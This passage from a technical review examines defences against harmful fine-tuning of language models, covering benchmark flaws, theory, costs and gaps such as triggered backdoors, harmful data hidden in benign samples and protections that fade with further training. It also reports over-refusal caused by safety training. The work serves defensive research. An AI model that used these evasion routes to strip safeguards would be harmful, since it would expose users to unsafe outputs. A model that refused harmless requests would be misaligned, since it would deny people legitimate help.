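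The pattern differs on the larger models. On Llama, SafeGrad matched plain SFT's accuracy of about 36% and had a lower harmful score, 82.4% against 89.4%. The chance constraint lowered the harmful score further, to 79.4%, but accuracy fell to 26.8%. On Qwen-3.5-9B, plain SFT reached 30.0% accuracy, below the released model's 38.0%, while Lisa reached 51.7% and Booster 59.7%. Plain SFT's accuracy is therefore not always the upper limit on what a model can learn from the data.

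### Why SST-2 and AG News hide the cost

The aligned Qwen-3.5-4B scored 94.0% on SST-2 before fine-tuning, and plain SFT raised this only to 97.3%. Safe LoRA and AsFT, which had prevented the model from learning arithmetic, both scored 95.2%. With 200 test sentences, the standard error at this level is about 1.5 points, so the test can hardly distinguish a model that learned the task from one that did not.

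AG News is even less informative. The aligned model and plain SFT both scored 89.0%, so fine-tuning produced no gain that a defence could reduce. The released model scored 100%, probably because the scoring rule accepts any answer that contains the correct label. An answer that mentions all four topics would always pass. Under the same rule, the released Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.5%, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 75% for this model in their GradShield experiments.

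### Weaknesses of the benchmark

Entesari and Fazlyab tuned their own method on Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2 with half the data harmful, which is one of the conditions in their main comparison. For the other defences, they took settings from the original papers where they could. Those defences might have done better if tuned on the same model, especially Safe LoRA, whose threshold needs adjusting for each model.

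Each accuracy score comes from 200 test items. At 27% accuracy, that sample size alone gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The chance constraint's 9.7-point gain over the aligned Qwen-3.5-4B is therefore uncertain, though accuracy also rose by 7.5 points on the larger Qwen model and 9.3 on Llama.

The arithmetic scores may partly measure the format of the answers. The released Llama-3.1-8B scored 18.5% on GSM8K in this benchmark and 86% in the GradShield experiments. The benchmark cuts off each answer after 256 tokens and checks for an exact final number, so it may mark correct solutions wrong if they are too long or end in an unexpected way. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's short solutions would then raise the score by teaching the model to finish within the limit. AsFT and Safe LoRA could have lost some of their accuracy because their models learned less well to keep answers short.

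The alignment stage is the most serious problem, because it made two of the three models less safe. The harmful score rose from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B. The learning rate in this stage was 50 times that of the later fine-tuning, so it may have damaged the developers' own safety training. The chance constraint then preserves this less safe model, so a harmful score of 79.4% on Llama counts as a success.

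Aligning Llama with Antibody's first stage and then fine-tuning it on GSM8K with the chance constraint produced a model with a harmful score of 54.3% and an accuracy of 30.0%. It was about as safe as the released model and 11.5 points more accurate. For both Qwen models, the same combination produced a model that was safer than the released one but less accurate.

### Why SafeGrad did so much better in its own paper

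Yi and colleagues report an average harmful score of 3.8% for SafeGrad on GSM8K, compared with 49.5% in the benchmark. Much of the gap comes from differences in the judge and the starting model. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned released models directly and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3. The benchmark's classifier flags 43.0% of the released Qwen-3.5-4B's answers and 35.0% of the aligned model's. SafeGrad's KL loss pulls the model towards the aligned one, so a benchmark score far below 35% would be surprising.

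The poison ratio explains less. Yi and colleagues used ratios from 5% to 25%, but in the benchmark, lowering the ratio from 50% to 5% only reduced SafeGrad's harmful score on GSM8K from 49.5% to 41.5%.

Part of the gap remains after these adjustments. Both papers tested SST-2 with 25% harmful data. In the original paper, SafeGrad cut the harmful score from 53.8% to 4.2%, a reduction of 92%. In the benchmark, it cut the score from 51.6% to 41.5%, which is 61% of the way back to the aligned model's score. The benchmark used different models and trained for 20 passes instead of 10, and either difference could have made the defence less effective.

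### A theory of the trade-off

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on what a model loses under two fine-tuning strategies, one that adds a penalty for the loss on a safety dataset and one that keeps the weights within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the aligned model. The paper measures both safety and capability by the gap between the model's average loss on a dataset and the lowest loss that any model could reach.

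For the penalty, they assume that log-probabilities are bounded and that the model can represent the ideal answers to both datasets. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the safety gap is at most a term proportional to $1/\lambda$ plus terms that grow as the provider's safety dataset departs from the data originally used for alignment. The limit on the capability gap is

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x} q(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_{\text{safe}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\mu_{\text{task}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

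The sum covers only prompts that can occur in both datasets. Here $q(x)$ is the prompt's frequency in the safety dataset, and $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{task}}$ are the ideal answer distributions. If such prompts make up 1% of the safety dataset and the divergence on each is 2, a penalty weight of 1 raises task loss by at most 0.02, and a weight of 5 raises it by at most 0.1.

If the datasets share no prompts, the upper limit on the loss in task performance is zero, so the theory predicts that a penalty on harmful requests, however strong, will not reduce performance on arithmetic. The theory's assumptions leave out the difficulties that arise because real models have to use the same weights for both kinds of prompt and train for a limited number of steps. "Fundamental" is also too strong a word, because an upper limit on the loss does not prove that any loss is unavoidable.

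They assume that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the safety loss by at most $Lr$, so under a distance limit of $\varepsilon$ the safety gap grows by at most $L\varepsilon$. They also assume that the task loss has curvature of at most $M$, and state that this loss must fall by at least $\lVert g\rVert^2/(2M)$, where $g$ is the task gradient at the aligned weights. This second bound does not hold for every $\varepsilon$. For example, if the task loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the aligned model is at $\theta = 1$, then $g$ and $M$ are both 1 and the formula gives a fall of at least 0.5. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, however, the weight can reach only 0.9, and the loss falls by 0.095.

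The same assumption does give a valid result when $\varepsilon$ is at most $\lVert g\rVert/M$. A step of length $\varepsilon$ against the gradient lowers the task loss by at least

$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert - \tfrac12 M\varepsilon^2,$$

which is exactly 0.095 in the example. A tighter limit therefore reduces both the possible harm and the guaranteed learning, in nearly the same proportion when $\varepsilon$ is small.

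Chen and colleagues aligned the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a set of general instructions, and then fine-tuned it on other data. With the penalty, the capability gap was smallest for code-editing data, which has little in common with Orca. A penalty on distance kept the alignment loss low but let the model learn less than a penalty on the alignment loss did. The benchmark results were similar. Models trained with AsFT and Safe LoRA, which restrict the weights, learned nothing on GSM8K, while the model trained with SafeGrad, which uses a safety loss, learned most of the task. However, Orca does not consist of refusals, so Chen and colleagues' experiments measure how well the model retained its general instruction training.

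### Learning rate and batch size

Ordinary training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, can also protect refusals without a safety dataset. In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on the harmless Alpaca data. The harmfulness rate reached 46.4% with a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 16. It was 16.1% with a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128. Training for three or five passes over the data instead of one made little difference.

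Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested whether careful settings could replace special defences. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per update, and trained for longer when learning was slow. They also tried A-GEM, an older gradient-correcting method from research on continual learning, which needs safety data. The results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned on the harmless Dolly data, were:

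| Training | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | Harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 16.0 | 4.46 | 80.5 |
| Best settings | 4.6 | 4.89 | 74.8 |
| A-GEM | 0.6 | 3.81 | 67.6 |
| Moving average of weights | 2.7 | 4.33 | 80.0 |

The last column gives the score on complicated but harmless prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak material. Better settings removed most of the harm but lowered this score by almost six points, and A-GEM lowered it by 13 points. On Qwen2.5-3B, the best settings reduced attack success from 63.5% to 13.3% but did not fully restore safety.

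MT-Bench is a weak measure of learning here because a model could score well by staying close to its starting point. Hsu and colleagues measured a score of 6.31 for Llama-2 before any fine-tuning. The results still show that default settings make a poor baseline, because a defence that appears to remove ten points of harm may do no better than a lower learning rate.

Much of the research already uses a low learning rate. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, recommends 0.00001 because it limits the rise in harm while still letting the model learn SST-2. The benchmark of Entesari and Fazlyab uses the same rate. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harm rises to a plateau at rates above 0.00005, so testing a defence only at 0.00001 exposes it to a fairly mild attack.

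A low learning rate does not always preserve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models on another model's responses to prevent jailbreaks, but jailbreaks succeeded more often afterwards. No learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0002 produced a net improvement in safety.

How new the answers are to the model may matter as much as the settings. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared training on human-written answers to the Dolly and Alpaca prompts with training on the model's own answers, and found that the model's own answers damaged safety much less. This helps to explain why it is hard to preserve safety without limiting learning, since customers usually fine-tune a model to give answers it would not already give.

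### Early stopping

Stopping training early preserves safety only if the model learns the task before it becomes harmful. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this order in emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples, such as faulty code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Early stopping avoided the problem in 71% of cases and kept 93% of task performance on average. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were not accessible, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

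In the experiments on an answer's first tokens, most of the damage to refusals came within the first ten steps of fine-tuning, even when the data was harmless dialogue summaries. Early stopping would come too late to prevent this, but warming up the learning rate gradually protected refusals when the data was harmless.

### Weight averaging

The moving average that Kim and colleagues describe is

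$$\bar\theta_t = \eta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights and $\eta$ is 0.25 in their best experiment. After ten steps, the original weights have a share of $0.25^{10}$ in this average, or about one part in a million. The average is then almost identical to the latest weights, so the formula cannot explain a fall in attack success from 16.0% to 2.7%. The actual procedure may have kept a stronger link to the original model.

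A simpler version averages only once, after training. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, combine the aligned weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{ft}}.$$

This equals the aligned model plus $\lambda$ times the whole weight update, so it shrinks the update without changing its direction.

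Shrinking the fine-tuning update can help because safety and task performance may respond differently to its size. Suppose the task loss is quadratic along the update and reaches its minimum at full size, while the safety loss is zero at the aligned model and grows with the square of the distance from it. Then a fraction $\lambda$ of the update keeps $1-(1-\lambda)^2$ of the task improvement and only $\lambda^2$ of the harm. For example, halving the update keeps 75% of the improvement and 25% of the harm.

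Farn and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by task performance on validation data, without looking at safety. Each cell gives the task score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then its attack success rate on HEx-PHI, in per cent:

| Task | Before | Plain SFT | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 12.4 | 69.2 / 6.4 |
| Medical answers | 52.4 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 38.9 | 57.4 / 4.1 |
| Writing code | 71.6 / 1.2 | 74.2 / 11.7 | 75.3 / 4.3 |
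| Calling software tools | 89.8 / 1.2 | 89.9 / 3.5 | 92.7 / 2.4 |

Averaging improved both measures on every task, so part of the harm from plain SFT came from changing the weights more than the task required. Other common ways to restrain training were less reliable. On the reasoning task, weight decay raised attack success to 30.7% and dropout to 36.0%.

All the training data in these experiments was harmless. If a customer uploads harmful answers, the model learns them through the same update as the task, so shrinking the update weakens both the harmful behaviour and the task performance. Averaging protects against careless customers with little loss of task accuracy, but these experiments don't show that it protects against malicious ones.

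### Computing costs

Entesari and Fazlyab timed Lisa, the chance constraint, SafeGrad and AsFT on the same graphics card. The other rows below come from separate experiments on each method, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Training time compared with plain SFT | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | 1.0 | A short projection after training |
| Lisa | 1.0 per step | A safety dataset |
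| CWAC | 1.05 to 1.1 | Nearly seven hours of preparation per model |
| PACT | 1.6 | 80% more memory and a matching base model |
| SEAL, keeping 80% of the data | 1.7 to 2.1 | A new selector for every dataset, included in the time |
| Antibody | 1.8 | 5.8 hours of safety training per model instead of one |
| Chance constraint | 2.1 per step | 15% more memory |
| GradShield | 2.25 for one search | No second run if the first model passes the safety test |
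| SafeGrad | 2.4 per step | 80% more memory |
| AsFT | 3.8 per step | 11% more memory and an unaligned version of the model |

AsFT is the slowest per step even though it uses no safety data, probably because its penalty requires multiplying by large matrices in every trained layer. A more efficient implementation could shorten each step.

The defences add only minutes of training time for a typical test upload. The benchmark's 2,000 training steps on Qwen-3.5-4B would take about 5 minutes with plain SFT, 9 with the chance constraint, 11 with SafeGrad and 18 with AsFT. A customer with an upload of this size would notice the lost accuracy long before the extra computing time. Memory could matter more to a provider, because a method that needs 80% more memory may not fit on the same graphics card.

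## Harm that these filters miss

Customers notice when a model becomes less accurate at their task, but harm that a defence misses is harder to detect, because the defence and its safety test often use the same kind of prompts. A model can pass the test and still be unsafe on other prompts.

### Behaviour outside the safety dataset

A safety gradient covers only the behaviour that its dataset measures. Suppose a model has three weights and the safety gradient is (1, 0, 0). A second kind of harm, absent from the dataset, has the loss gradient (0, 1, 0). If the task gradient is (−1, −2, 2), SafeGrad's projection changes it to (0, −2, 2). The step no longer raises the measured safety loss, but it still raises the unmeasured loss by twice the learning rate. Adding the safety gradient to the projected gradient doesn't reduce this increase, because the safety gradient's second entry is zero.

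Different kinds of harmful request probably overlap more than this, since safety gradients share a small number of directions. Other safe behaviour, such as protecting privacy, may overlap much less. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on harmless conversations about emotional situations or customer service. Accuracy on PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model shares personal information only where appropriate, fell by 17% to 24%. Safety on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks, changed by at most 2%. Goel and colleagues tested no filters, but a filter that used a safety dataset of refusals would probably have intervened little.

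A defence can also stop harm from spreading to new topics while leaving it in the topic the model was fine-tuned on. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical advice. Afterwards, 19.8% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Mixing in 5% carefully selected harmless examples reduced this to 1.5%, but the rate on medical questions stayed at about 52%. They count this as an advantage because they wanted defences that still let the model learn narrow behaviour, though it would be a failure for a provider worried about medical advice.

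Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors and training data that hides harmful content in a cipher from the scope of GradShield. A model compromised in either way could still refuse every ordinary test prompt.

### Harmful content inside harmless examples

In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied training examples that contain a harmful question and answer alongside a harmless task. Two safety classifiers blocked far fewer of these mixed examples than of the same harmful material on its own. Methods that delete or weight whole examples can't separate the two parts, and the constrained loss applies strong limits only to an answer's first five tokens.

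Their defence, Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT), evaluates each token with two frozen models: the aligned model and a copy made unsafe by training on harmful data. Let $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ be the probabilities that these models give the training token, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the logarithms of the current model's probability divided by each of them. The loss is

$$-\sum_t \frac1\beta\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_+ - c\,r_-)\big), \qquad c = 1-4\min\left(\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_++\pi_-},\,\frac12\right),$$

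where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is calculated separately for each token. Differentiating multiplies the token's ordinary SFT gradient by $(1-c)\,\sigma(\beta(c\,r_- - r_+))$. An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which keeps the logistic factor very close to one half. The weight is therefore approximately

$$w \approx \min\left(1,\;\frac{2\pi_+}{\pi_++\pi_-}\right).$$

A token keeps its full weight if the aligned and unsafe models both give it a probability of 0.3. If the aligned model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model gives it 0.19, its weight is 0.1. In practice, DR-SFT is therefore close to ordinary SFT with fixed token weights. If the two reference models were identical, every weight would be close to 1 and the protection would almost disappear.

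In the table below, each cell gives the task score and then the attack success rate, in per cent, after training on mixed examples:

| Model and task | Plain SFT | Lisa | Constrained loss | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 40.6 / 42.2 | 31.0 / 22.7 | 37.4 / 20.3 | 38.1 / 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 76.1 / 81.2 | 73.9 / 57.7 | 74.8 / 51.8 | 74.4 / 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GSM8K | 63.4 / 91.5 | 63.0 / 72.8 | 62.1 / 51.8 | 64.5 / 42.0 |
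| Llama-2-7B, Samsum | 51.5 / 77.2 | 51.4 / 65.5 | 50.4 / 74.7 | 49.1 / 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Samsum | 51.1 / 83.3 | 52.4 / 62.7 | 52.3 / 74.1 | 50.1 / 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Samsum | 50.5 / 90.0 | 51.0 / 82.4 | 50.7 / 82.7 | 47.9 / 75.4 |

DR-SFT was the safest method in every row and lowered the task score by at most 2.6 points compared with plain SFT. An and colleagues describe attack success rates of 1% to 3% "across several configurations", but only Llama-2 with GSM8K reached that level. When the harmful examples stood alone, DR-SFT kept the rate between 1.8% and 3.9% on all three models, so mixing harmful examples with harmless content removed much of the method's protection. This may be because the unsafe reference model is worse at recognising harmful answers in the middle of other text. They acknowledge that the method depends on which harms and attack patterns the reference model has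 learned.

In a backdoor version of the attack, Llama-2 fine-tuned with plain SFT answered 1.8% of harmful prompts without the trigger and 85.5% with it. With DR-SFT, the rates were 0.6% and 26.3%. A test without the trigger would have made both models look safe.

### Damage without a measured conflict

A filter that acts only on gradient conflict may do nothing when the customer's data is harmless. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.02 on such data, which means no conflict. Yet in the Safe LoRA experiments, harmless Alpaca data raised Llama-2's attack success rate to 86.67%. Springer and colleagues found that LoRA training on 100 arithmetic problems raised Qwen3-1.7B's harmfulness grade from 1.24 to 3.63 on a 1-to-5 scale. The same data barely changed Llama-3.2-3B's grade, which went from 1.11 to 1.10, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

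Curvature is one reason why a step can do harm without a conflict. To second order, a plain task step changes the safety loss by

$$-\eta\,g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac12\eta^2\,g_{\text{task}}^{\top}H\,g_{\text{task}},$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the safety loss. Suppose the dot product is 0.02, the curvature term $g_{\text{task}}^{\top}Hg_{\text{task}}$ is 100 and the learning rate is 0.001. The first part lowers the loss by 0.00002 and the second raises it by 0.00005, so safety gets worse although the gradients agree. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the first part is larger and the loss falls. This may partly explain why low learning rates protect refusals.

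SafeGrad's KL loss and the chance constraint can still respond to such drift once it has begun, provided that the safety dataset registers it.

Springer and colleagues propose an overlap score that estimates how far a weight update moves a model in directions that matter for safe answers. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the damaging datasets from the others. It did not clearly do so with LoRA, which most of the experiments on these defences use. They propose using the score to predict harm before deployment, but a provider can calculate it only after training the model, because the calculation uses the finished weight update.

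*DataShield* (2026) removes the examples in harmless-looking datasets that weaken safety. It describes an earlier method, Bi-Anchoring, that compares each example's gradient with those of a harmful and a safe reference set. Such filters can reduce the damage, but Guo and colleagues found that even the harmless examples with the least conflict could weaken refusals.

### When the optimiser changes the step

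The first-order guarantees behind gradient filters apply to the step that the filter calculates, and AdamW's rescaling can turn it into a harmful one.

Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 1) and the projected task gradient is (1, −1). These are at right angles, so the task part should not change the safety loss. Now let the optimiser multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 1. The result depends on the weight $\lambda$ that the method gives the safety gradient:

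| Safety weight | Combined gradient | After scaling | Predicted change in safety loss without scaling | Predicted change with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.1, −0.9) | (0.11, −0.9) | −0.2η | +0.79η |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0.2, 0) | −2η | −0.2η |

With a safety weight of 0.1, the scaled step raises the safety loss. With a weight of 1, it lowers the loss, but only a tenth as much as the unscaled step does. At a weight of about 0.82, the scaled step leaves the loss unchanged.

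SafeGrad's default weight of 1 does not guarantee a safe step. If the safety gradient were (0.1, 0.1), a weight of 1 would produce the same harmful step as in the first row. The KL loss can have a gradient this short while the model is still close to the aligned one.

This example is a worst case for its scaling factors. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives an upper limit on the component that rescaling can bring back. The limit is proportional to how unevenly the optimiser scales the weights. Here it is 0.45 × √2 × √2 = 0.9, and the scaled task gradient (0.1, −1) reaches it exactly.

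The effect appears much smaller in real training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* measured how much of the projected gradient returned to the protected directions after AdamW's scaling. On three models, the average was between 3.6% and 4.7% of the scaled gradient's length, compared with about 63% in the example. A return of about 4% could still matter if it consistently pointed against safety, because the component that SafeGrad's projection removes is only about 5% as long as the task gradient at a poison ratio of 25%. The measurement does not show that the return consistently points that way.

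*Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) proposes fixing this by defining the projection using the optimiser's scaling. A simple version projects after scaling. In the example, this changes (0.1, −1) to (0.55, −0.55), which is again at right angles to the safety gradient.

### Continued training and open weights

Defences built into a model before release can fade with further training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defences, including Vaccine, Booster and the alignment stage of Antibody. Each represents the attack in a limited way, such as by small changes to the model or a short simulated attack. Enough further training can move the model beyond the conditions it was prepared for, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

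Researchers tested six of these defences on four open models by training the models on harmful data for three passes. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

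One defence, VAA, kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 on the Zephyr model. However, the defended model's general capability score was 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Some other attacks also reduced the model's capability, making it less useful to an attacker. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful fine-tuning.

These experiments do not show that the protection from SafeGrad or the chance constraint would fade in the same way on a fine-tuning service, where the filter acts throughout training. But anyone who has the weights, including a customer who receives them from a service that used a filter, can train them further without one.

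### Broader data, testing and combined defences

The most direct fix for the coverage problem is a larger safety dataset, but training on more refusals can make a model refuse harmless requests. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but needless refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

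Training on-policy, with answers the model itself has written, can reduce needless refusals. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from outside sources with checked answers from the target model, and needless refusals fell from 15.20% to 5.20%. Training on matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts reduced needless refusals on held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

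Kaczér and colleagues found that, for the model trained on harmful medical advice, the choice of examples mattered more than who wrote the answers. With randomly chosen harmless examples, 4.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned when the example answers came from an outside source, and 4.9% when the model had written them itself. The rate fell to 1.5% with examples selected because deliberately misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. Each figure comes from a single run. Adding more outside answers made the model's responses less coherent, but adding more of its own answers did not.

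A KL penalty on the customer's examples doesn't require a list of harms, but it can prevent the model from learning unusual tasks. Kaczér and colleagues tested it on arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. On the three harder levels, accuracy was 0% to 1% with the penalty, compared with 30% to 38% for plain SFT.

Testing after training can catch damage from any cause, including curvature and the optimiser's rescaling. If a model passes all 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%. This estimate does not cover prompts with an unknown trigger or untested behaviour, such as protecting privacy. The provider should therefore draw test prompts from different sources than the safety dataset and repeat the test after any further training.

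Combining defences helps most when they fail on different examples. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful examples will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same examples. Gao and colleagues' NeuronGuard spreads refusal across more of the network and corrects gradient conflicts, but both steps use the same safety loss, so a gap in the data used for that loss could weaken both. Pairing a gradient filter with token-level checks and a separate test of the finished model would give the provider more independent chances to catch the harm.
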